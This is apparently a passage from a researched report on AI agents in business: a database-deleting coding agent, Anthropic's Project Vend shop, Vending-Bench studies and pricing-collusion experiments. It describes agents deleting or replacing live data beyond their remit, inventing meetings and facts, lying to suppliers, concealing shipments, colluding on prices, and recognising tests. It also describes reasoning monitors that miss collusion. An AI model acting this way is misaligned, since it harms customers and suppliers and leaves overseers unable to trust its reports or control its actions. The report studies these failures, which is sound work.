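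Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A reviewer who saw a step that deleted a customer-facing environment would very likely have objected. But review gets weaker as agents produce more for people to check. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project, according to TechTarget. Amazon also had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, Rosner-Uddin reported, which adds to the number of changes awaiting review.

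Requests for permission have a similar weakness. Suppose an engineer approves 100 agent actions a day and one in 5,000 is dangerous. A dangerous one then comes up about every ten weeks, by which time clicking "approve" has become a reflex. Some programmers switch the requests off to save time. Crane wants only destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. This would keep such requests rare.

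Railway changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as deletions made through its dashboard already did. With this delay, PocketOS could have undone the deletion within minutes. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and Cooper's team restored the database from its backups. PocketOS didn't know that any backups had survived, because the agent's request made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Backups therefore need to be stored where an agent's credentials can't reach them, and customers need to know that they exist. Crane also asked hosting companies to publish how quickly they can restore lost data.

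Crane and Railway disagree about credentials. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admitted that Railway's screens did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing its services' domains, presumably including live ones, and the project and environment limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works more than what it can do there. A token for the live project might still have been able to delete the live volume. Crane's demand for limits on each type of operation goes further. Customers made similar requests after the incident in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum.

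Even perfectly narrow credentials would leave some risk. An agent that could only add and remove domains could have removed the web address of every rental firm PocketOS serves. Permissions limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but whether an action is sensible depends on the circumstances. An agent that can do useful work on a live system can usually also damage it. Companies also lose track of the permissions they have granted, as Amazon did with its engineer's role and PocketOS with its token.

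Delayed deletion covers only what a system treats as a deletion, so it would not help if an agent overwrote every booking with a wrong date. According to Replit's documentation, users have seven days to recover a live database they removed by mistake, but recovering rows or tables deleted from an existing database is a separate process.

Railway recommends that agents use the routes it has designed for them, which offer a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab overstates the protection this gives in writing that it makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". A month after the PocketOS incident, the customer siriuswitje (2026) reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that Railway's own agent had swapped a volume holding 433 MiB of data for an empty one while attempting a recovery. The report is unconfirmed, and the original volume may have survived. But attaching a new volume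 is the kind of action that such a tool is supposed to offer, and a rule against deletion would not have blocked it.

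## AI agents running vending businesses

An AI agent that runs a business can lose money through hundreds of small decisions, each of which looks reasonable to the customer who asked for it. By comparison, a coding agent can delete a database with one command, and somebody usually notices within hours. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its models run a shop in its San Francisco office. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed finding out what the model would agree to.

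### The first months of Project Vend

Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents on business tasks. The shop had a small fridge, a few baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent running it, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a set of tools. It searched the web for products, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, an office chat service. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge on request and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler. Claudius kept notes on its cash and stock because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window.

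The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. Anthropic reports that Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

The steepest loss came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee asked for one as a joke, more requests followed, and Claudius began to promote "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, then bought a large batch to sell at a loss.

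Customers also talked Claudius into discounts, so in effect anyone who asked paid less, though nobody had chosen this as a policy. When an employee asked why it offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes. It was offering them again within days.

The strangest episode, which cost very little, began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service, and it later wrote that it had signed its contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded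 a meeting, which never took place, in which that team said somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or what ended it.

Anthropic had trained the model to be a helpful assistant, and suspected that this made Claudius too willing to grant whatever customers requested, including discounts.

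### Newer models and better tools

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with better results. Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced the original model. Anthropic rewrote the instructions and gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a view of its stock that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also send payment links and collect payment before ordering. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

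Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools over the same months, so the profit figures can't show how much each change contributed. The most instructive addition probably contributed little or nothing.

### An AI chief executive

Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on it to perform and to stop it from giving so much away. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. Cash also announced rules, including that it had to approve all financial decisions and that nothing should sell at a margin under 50%.

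The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and half as many items were given away, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic counts both refunds and store credits as revenue lost entirely, whereas a discount loses only part of the price.

The effect on the shop's finances depends on the initial size of each kind of concession. Anthropic reported the proportions but not the sums, so the dollar amounts in this table are invented.

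| Concession | Before Cash | After Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $3 | 100, costing $300 | 20, costing $60 |
| Free items worth $10 | 10, costing $100 | 5, costing $50 |
| Refunds of $15 | 10, costing $150 | 30, costing $450 |
| Store credits of $15 | 10, costing $150 | 20, costing $300 |
| Total | $700 | $860 |

In this example the shop gives away 23% more than before, although the figure that Anthropic most wanted to reduce has dropped by four-fifths. If *D*, *G*, *R* and *C* are the original monthly costs of discounts, free items, refunds and credits, and the average size of each stays the same, the total changes by

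$$2R + C - 0.8D - 0.5G$$

A shop would make money if it rarely gave refunds at the start and lose money if it gave many. Anthropic says its shop may have begun to make money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

Cash's margin rule applied to the price at the time of sale. Suppose the shop pays $12 for a hat and sells it for $30, a margin of 60%. A customer asks for $10 off, which would reduce the margin to 40%, so the agents refuse. The customer pays $30, complains that the hat arrived late, and gets a full refund. The sale complied with the rule, but the shop lost $30 of revenue instead of the $10 the discount would have cost.

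Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either agent was trying to get around the rule. Both tended to agree to requests, and they could still grant refunds and credits. Part of the increase may also have come from growth, since more orders bring more complaints. Tracking all revenue given up per $100 of sales would have accounted for growth and shown whether the losses had only shifted from one category to another. Similarly, the telecoms agent in the earlier example would look successful to a manager who watched only complaint times, because it cut them by closing complaints early.

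Cash was also less strict than the fall in discounts suggests. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about 89% of all such requests. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours, congratulating each other in capitals on "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions.

### Why a checklist helped more than a manager

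In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products immediately, with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Anthropic then instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic lists this procedure among its most effective changes and compares it to the checklists that help human employees avoid common mistakes.

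The checklist worked because it sent the agent to look for information it lacked, such as a supplier's current price. Cash, by contrast, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it mostly applied the same judgement to the same information. If Claudius proposed unwise concessions on 10% of orders, a manager who approved one in ten of them, independently of why Claudius had proposed them, would let through unwise concessions on 1% of orders. If Cash approved unwise concessions at the same rate as requests in general, about 89%, it would let them through on 8.9% of orders.

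Some of the other changes left even less to Claudius's judgement. For instance, once customers paid before it placed an order, it no longer had to decide whether to trust them. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, was also more useful than the manager. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, and it even found a way to make money on some tungsten cubes.

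However, a checklist covers only the situations its author thought of, and this one was an instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

### The onion contract

An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions from a supplier in January, and the two sides would settle the difference from the agreed price. If onions cost $0.80 a pound by then, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and if they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60.

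The shop would have bet on the price of onions without handling any, and the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts. Neither agent objected. Businesses fix prices in advance for many goods, and the model missed the exception for onions. The support chatbots discussed earlier can go wrong in the same way when a company's policy differs from its competitors'. The agents cancelled the plan only because another employee told them about the law.

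Other employees found weaknesses in how Claudius judged authority and evidence. When one reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone. During the vote on a name for the new manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to intervene.

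Anthropic later invited reporters at the Wall Street Journal to test the shop in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Most shops face less deliberate manipulation, but a business open to the public can't choose its customers, and one person who finds a weakness can tell others.

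### A shop with human employees

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and responsibility for two human employees.

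Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors, wrote job advertisements and interviewed the applicants. It did not at first tell them that their boss would be an AI agent, and it forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, though it persuaded one employee to come in at short notice (SFist, *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, 2026). Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on reporting by The New York Times, adds that errors in the staff schedule later closed the shop for several days. An employee said Luna constantly ordered candles. Luna also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers while equipping the staff area, then put them on sale.

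The rent is $7,500 a month, so the whole budget would cover about 13 months, with nothing left for stock or wages. The shop charged $28 for a printed mug, so it would have to sell 268 mugs a month to pay the rent, even if the mugs cost it nothing. Slashdot, summarising a visit by the news site SFGate in September 2026, described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence about sales, but the high rent also suggests that the shop was losing money.

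Andon Labs told Luna to turn a profit, and the shop is doing badly by that measure. But the founders told reporters that they did not expect it to be lucrative, because they opened it to learn what agents get wrong. Mistakes such as the thousand unwanted toilet-seat covers are useful for that purpose. Andon Labs formally employs the two staff and guarantees their pay, which limits how much Luna's mistakes can harm them.

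Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, made a better start running a café in Stockholm, judging by PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Some customers may have come for the novelty of an AI-run café, and a few weeks of trade are little evidence of whether a business can last.

### Competing agents in a simulated market

Researchers can rerun a bad week in a simulation, but not in a real shop. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation the company uses. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, pays $2 a day for its location, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and moves goods from storage to the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent is told it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

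In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They see each other's prices and stock, can trade, and can send each other private emails, but each is scored on its own profit. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Andon Labs, analysed 2,583 of these emails in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. The emails came from 20 one-year simulations, most with four agents, and involved 13 models. The team also checked the agents' instructions, where readable records existed, and found nothing that encouraged or prohibited deception.

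Li and colleagues call an email misaligned if it contains a threat, manipulation, a proposal to coordinate retail prices or divide the market, or a demonstrably false factual claim. An email can count even if the sender did not mean to deceive. Raising prices independently and pooling orders to meet a supplier's minimum do not count.

The classification had three stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each email, with the names of the models hidden, and assigned it to a category. Next, the same model extracted every checkable claim, such as "I sent you $40 yesterday", and an ordinary program compared each claim with the simulator's records. If a claim was materially false, the email counted as misaligned regardless of its category from the first stage. Finally, Sonnet 4.6 read a summary of the sender's reasoning just before it sent the email and looked for signs that the sender knew it was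 misleading the recipient.

### False claims that agents could have checked

This procedure classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and about three-quarters of the businesses sent at least one. False factual claims made up about 65% of them, and proposals or signals to coordinate prices or share the market made up about 21%.

The researchers repeated the whole procedure with two other models as judges and also tried stricter and looser ways of counting.

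| Way of counting | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra as judge | 10.4% |
| All three judges agree | 7.4% |
| At least one judge flags the email | 16.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, leaving out false factual claims | 4.4% |

It is hard to say whether the false claims were lies. Among the flagged emails whose reasoning was available, Sonnet 4.6 found confirmed intent in none of the 131 that involved a false claim, and in 33 of the 87 that involved something else. The other two judges found it in 3% to 5% of the false-claim emails they examined. But in another 69 emails that had looked harmless, the reasoning showed that the sender knew it was misrepresenting something. The judges saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed other cases.

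Carelessness explains at least part of the pattern. Li and colleagues found 755 emails with a claim that the sender could have checked with one of its tools. The sender had checked at least one such claim immediately beforehand in only about a fifth of them. Checking did not reliably prevent errors. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, and the list of transactions in their bank account would have shown the truth each time. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at that list within the previous simulated day.

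The agents' promises were not much more dependable. In neutral emails, agents made 467 promises to transfer money or goods, and they kept only 32% within the time the researchers allowed. They kept 57% of the 58 promises in misaligned emails, which is evidence that those emails were not just talk by confused agents. A company whose agent deals with other companies' agents has reason to worry about the neutral emails too, because a supplier that plans around a promised payment loses money if it doesn't arrive, even if nobody meant to deceive it.

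### Retaliation, low stock and capability

An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if the recipient had recently sent it one. The odds were 1.65 times higher when at least one of the last five emails from that recipient had been misaligned, and 1.58 times higher when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that simulation. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

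$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If an agent normally sends a misaligned email 10% of the time, its odds of doing so are 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 1.65 gives 0.183, or a probability of 15.5%. For low stock, the probability would be 14.9%. Both increases are moderate, and most emails would still be unobjectionable.

The association with earlier emails is better supported than the one with low stock. It remained, at 1.42, when the researchers compared each agent only with itself, so it does not merely reflect a few badly behaved models writing to each other. The association with low stock weakened when the other two models acted as judges, and its uncertainty range then included no effect. Falling revenue had no detectable influence, but the team could calculate a revenue trend for only 196 emails.

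The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days over the year. The researchers had expected the opposite, because agents tend to become less coherent over long runs and people often cheat more when a relationship is about to end. Perhaps the agents tested each other early on and then settled into routines. Bankruptcy removed some agents from the market, but this can't fully explain the decline, which also appeared within individual agents.

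Li and colleagues ranked twelve models by capability, measured as the profit each had made when running a machine alone, and found practically no correlation (−0.07) between that rank and the share of misaligned emails. Stronger models did not single out weaker ones either. With only twelve models, though, this kind of test would reliably detect only a strong relationship. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% and differed more between versions from the same developer than between developers. A company therefore can't infer an agent's conduct from the model's developer or performance.

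### How far the results carry

The labels come from AI judges, and the check against human judgement was small. One of the researchers, who had also written the rules for classifying the emails, labelled 50 by hand, and the first stage agreed with 92% of those labels. It detected 57% of the emails that the researcher considered misaligned and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. These figures fit a sample with only seven misaligned emails, of which the judge found four. If they held for the whole collection, the true rate would be

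$$\frac{0.126-0.023}{0.571-0.023}\approx 0.19$$

Li and colleagues estimate it at 18.7%, with a range of 6.7% to 55.7%. The range is wide because one detection more or fewer among seven emails changes the result a great deal. The calculation also leaves out the second stage, which finds false claims that a reader of the email could not spot. The 12.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate under the stated rules, and more likely to be too low than too high.

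The associations are observational. Two agents in a price war, for example, might both become more aggressive without either reacting to the other's emails. An experiment could settle this by inserting the same misleading email into a randomly chosen half of the simulations and comparing the replies.

The market was also artificial. Only AI agents took part in these exchanges, no court enforced contracts, and nobody reviewed emails before they went out. A real company could lose a supplier if its agent were caught inventing a payment. Andon Labs built the Arena, and one of its founders co-wrote the study. Outsiders who want to repeat the work must ask the company for access.

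### Newer models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports tests of three models released after those in the study. The company ran each model alone six times, then ran all three together in four Arena games. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it deliberately invented the number. This definition is stricter than that of Li and colleagues, who also counted honest mistakes.

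All three models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying its current one $1.00 per soda. It had asked for that price but had just paid $1.35. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the lower figures as what its previous distributor had charged. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to conceal duplicate shipments.

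The agent's lies to suppliers about competing offers were consistent with its instructions, which asked only for a high bank balance, and human buyers commonly bluff in the same way. Most owners would not want an agent to lie, however, because a business that deals with the same suppliers for years depends on their trust. An agent has little reason to protect that trust in a simulation that ends after twelve months.

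GPT-6 Astra earned the most, an average of $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying, so the results do not show that lying is necessary for success.

The form of misconduct also changed between model versions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its Arena games, even though it recognised at one point that this might break US competition law. It also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across those games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. A company that tested Opus 5.5 only for price-fixing would have found no misconduct.

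In November 2026 Andon Labs reported a problem with the simulation. Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, recognised that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper describing it, including how the simulated customers respond to prices. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 新智元, the model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were part of the test. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the published description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and costly refund demands. These suspicions may not fully explain the result, since Fable 5.1 had also earned much less than the Opus models.

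A model that identifies its situation as a test may behave more honestly because someone might read its emails, or less honestly because no real supplier would lose money. Andon Labs' scores can't show which effect occurred. Real shops avoid much of this problem, but each shop provides only one history instead of twenty.

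## Pricing agents that learned not to compete

In the simulated vending market, some agents emailed each other proposals to raise prices, and a company could have found these by reading the emails. Agents that only set prices exchange no messages to check, but in many experiments they have still ended up charging more than the competitive price, although nobody told them to cooperate. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. This is harder to notice than a deleted database or a shop that sells below cost, because it can happen without any single agent making an obvious mistake.

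### The pricing game

Most of this research uses the same game. Several sellers offer similar products, and in each round every seller sets a price without knowing what the others are about to charge. Each seller then sees all the prices and its own sales and profit, and the next round begins. Customers prefer lower prices, but they don't all switch to the cheapest seller, and some buy nothing if prices are too high. In the usual version, each unit costs the seller $1, and seller *i* sells this many units at price *p*:

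$$q_i = 100\times\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}+1}$$

The formula has the same form as softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, with low prices in place of high scores. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing.

At the competitive price, no seller can earn more by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would choose. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.473 and the monopoly price is $1.925. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports the profits at these prices, and the rows for a price cut are calculated from the formula.

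| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | $1.473 | 47.1 | $22.30 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.925 | 36.5 | $33.75 |
| One cuts its price: the cheaper seller | $1.65 | 63.3 | $41.20 |
| One cuts its price: the dearer seller | $1.925 | 21.1 | $19.50 |

Two sellers who both charge the monopoly price each earn 50% more than they would at the competitive price of $1.473. Either could earn 22% more for one round by cutting its price to $1.65, but the other would lose more than 40% of its profit and have good reason to cut too. Further cuts would bring both prices down towards the competitive level. High prices therefore last only if a cut is likely to bring retaliation.

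Researchers measure collusion with an index that places the sellers' average profit between the two benchmarks:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{average profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}$$

In the study those profits come from, two agents running a small DeepSeek reasoning model earned an average of $27.36 a round at an average price of $1.669. Their index is (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44, so they captured 44% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made.

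The index can be low even when prices are high. If both sellers charged $2.40, so many customers would leave that each seller would earn only about $20.10. The index would be −0.19, which looks like fierce competition, although customers would be paying 63% more than the competitive price.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed that simple learning programs can arrive at high prices on their own. Their programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every price it could charge in every situation. The situation, *s*, is the set of prices from the previous round. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and then it updates the estimate:

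$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here *π* is the profit just earned, *s′* is the new situation, *δ* is the weight on future profit, and *α* is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new estimate is 85% old estimate and 15% new evidence.

The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both later returned to the high price, although nobody had programmed them to do any of this.

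Such programs learn slowly. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Calvano's method in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* and treated a program as trained only once its preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. A shop that changed its prices daily would need 274 years to complete those rounds alone. Economists also disagree about what the high prices mean. Lee (2026) reviews the debate in *Who Leads and Who Collects* and reports that some studies have found that programs can appear to collude merely because they stopped experimenting too early.

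### Language models told only to seek profit

A language model needs no such training, because it has already learned from its training text how businesses set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was the first study to test whether pricing agents built on such models would collude. Two separate GPT-4 agents acted as sellers. Each could see the last 100 rounds and its own notes but could not send messages. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the team did 21 runs with each of two instructions.

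Both instructions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One also told it to do nothing that undermined profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both instructions, but they were much higher with the one about protecting profitability, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Neither instruction mentioned cooperation or retaliation, and a manager could have written either without suspecting that it would affect competition.

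The agents often expressed concern about price wars in their notes. To find out whether this concern affected prices, the team rewound finished games, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and resumed play. Prices rose significantly. This is much better evidence of a cause than the notes alone, just as a company learns more by rerunning a coding agent's task than by asking the agent why it deleted a database.

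Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the instructions but lower prices overall. With the profitability instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the other instruction. Only about 5% of runs with the profitability instruction ended above the monopoly price.

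*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some configurations led to prices near the monopoly level and others to the competitive price. Against simple programs that always slightly undercut their rivals, the agents set high prices and the programs followed.

### Why each price can look normal

Suppose two sellers both settle at $1.67, the average price in the DeepSeek experiment, and each earns about $29.50 a round. Either seller could maximise its immediate profit by cutting its price to $1.56, which would earn it $30.80 a round until its rival reacted. A manager who reviewed the agent's decision to stay at $1.67 would find that it had given up about 4% more profit in one round to avoid a possible price war. Most managers would approve, and the rival's manager would approve the same decision by the rival's agent for the same reason. Yet customers would pay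 13% more than the competitive price, and each company would earn about a third more than under competition.

Comparing the agent's prices with a company's usual baselines would not reveal anything unusual. The prices match the agent's past record if they have been high since its first month. They comply with an instruction to maximise profit, and they probably match the owner's intent too, since few owners object to high margins. The unexpected result appears only across the whole market, and each company sees only its own part of it.

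In a simulated market, researchers can calculate the competitive price because they wrote the formula for demand. A real company usually doesn't know its rivals' costs or how many customers would buy at each possible price, and a high price may have an ordinary cause such as a shortage. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* accepts that, for these reasons, the extent of collusion in real markets cannot be measured directly.

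### What the agents' reasoning reveals

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether a regulator could find collusion by reading the reasoning of AI models. They ran nine reasoning models in games of 300 rounds and used a language model to extract causal claims from each agent's reasoning, such as a claim that the rival's price affects its own. They then ran statistical tests on the actual prices, sales and profits to find which influenced which, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the claims matched these results.

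| Model | Index with two sellers | Index with three sellers | Match between reasoning and behaviour (two sellers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The other five models scored below zero on the index. Across all nine, Lee and Park found no reliable relationship between a model's index score and how accurately its reasoning described its behaviour, though with only nine models they could have detected only a strong one. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, but it still kept prices above the competitive level. An inspector looking for agents whose reasoning misrepresented their behaviour would have passed GPT-5.

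The two Claude models, by contrast, often wrote openly about cooperating and then priced accordingly, so someone checking their reasoning for collusion could have found it. The study therefore shows that reading the reasoning is useful but not enough by itself.

Another experiment showed a clearer gap between reasoning and behaviour. The certification paper's team used a technique called steering to alter a small DeepSeek model's internal calculations while it wrote. The index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the strength and direction of the change. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the agent was colluding, but its estimate always stayed between 32% and 34%. A panel of seven models did no better. The judges were all open-weight models, so a stronger judge might have noticed more, and real pricing agents would not normally be altered in this way.

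### Agents that can talk to each other

Investigators would have more evidence if sellers exchanged messages. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 to supply. The cheapest seller took the whole market, so competition should have pushed the price close to 10. In each of ten rounds, every agent set its price and could send the others a short message at the same time. No instruction mentioned collusion. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed high.

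The agents colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient, reward-seeking personality. The personality may have made a difference, but there were too few runs to show it. If three of the ten runs in the last two groups would have ended in collusion whatever the instructions, chance alone would have put all three in the same group one time in six. Being able to send messages did not make collusion certain, since the agents colluded in only four of the 15 runs.

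A company can prevent this kind of contact by not giving its pricing agent a way to message competitors. This safeguard would have made no difference in Fish and colleagues' experiment, where the agents could signal to each other only through prices.

### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to collude, but the effect depends heavily on the model. In the certification paper, this instruction raised the small DeepSeek model's average price from $1.67 to $1.90, although the index fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the price to $2.07 and lowered the index to 0.01, so a regulator who looked only at the index would have concluded that the agents were competing almost perfectly. GPT-5.4 responded better to such an instruction. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, an instruction to avoid collusion reduced the price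 set by two GPT-5-mini agents from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive price. An owner who added such a line without testing it could overcharge customers or lose nearly all the profit.

Garra compared a warning that the market was under supervision with two stronger measures, running each combination of remedy and instruction seven times. The first stronger measure was a hidden penalty. A simulated regulator estimated the chance of detection from how far prices exceeded the competitive level, multiplied it by the seller's accumulated overcharge, and deducted the result from the profit the agent saw. The agents did not know the rule, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had worked it out. The second was a new seller that set random prices around $1.47.

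| Remedy | Average price, "protect profitability" instruction | Average price, "experiment" instruction | Runs above the competitive price, "protect profitability" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | $1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| New seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The new seller had the largest effect, but any additional competitor lowers the competitive price, here to about $1.38. Garra's design can't show how much of the effect came from this ordinary competition and how much from disrupting the collusion. Prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily good, because sellers may be unable to sustain them. The penalty is easier to copy, since a company could build one into the profit figures its agent receives. The company would probably need a legal reason to do this, because it would give up profit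 that its competitors kept.

*Institutional AI* (2026) reported a similar result for sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, a written ban did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

### Markets where sellers use different systems

Most of these experiments gave every seller the same model and instructions. Real competitors buy software from different suppliers, see different data and have different goals. Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion is fragile under these conditions, citing a model and 100 runs of the game.

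In their model, two sellers keep prices high until one of them notices a cut, after which both charge the competitive price forever. A seller will resist the temptation to cut only if it values the next round's profit enough. If *δ* is the value today of a dollar earned in the next round, and *ρ* is the probability that the rival notices a cut, the condition is

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{(\pi^D-\pi^M)+\rho\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}$$

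where *π* is a seller's profit when it undercuts (*D*), when both charge the monopoly price (*M*), and when both charge the competitive price (*N*). With the profits in the first table, a seller whose rival notices every cut must value next round's dollar at 39 cents or more. If the rival notices only one cut in ten, the threshold rises to 87 cents. Both sellers must meet the condition, so one impatient or poorly informed seller can be enough to end the collusion.

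The experiments used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents told to value future profit | $1.80 | 22% |
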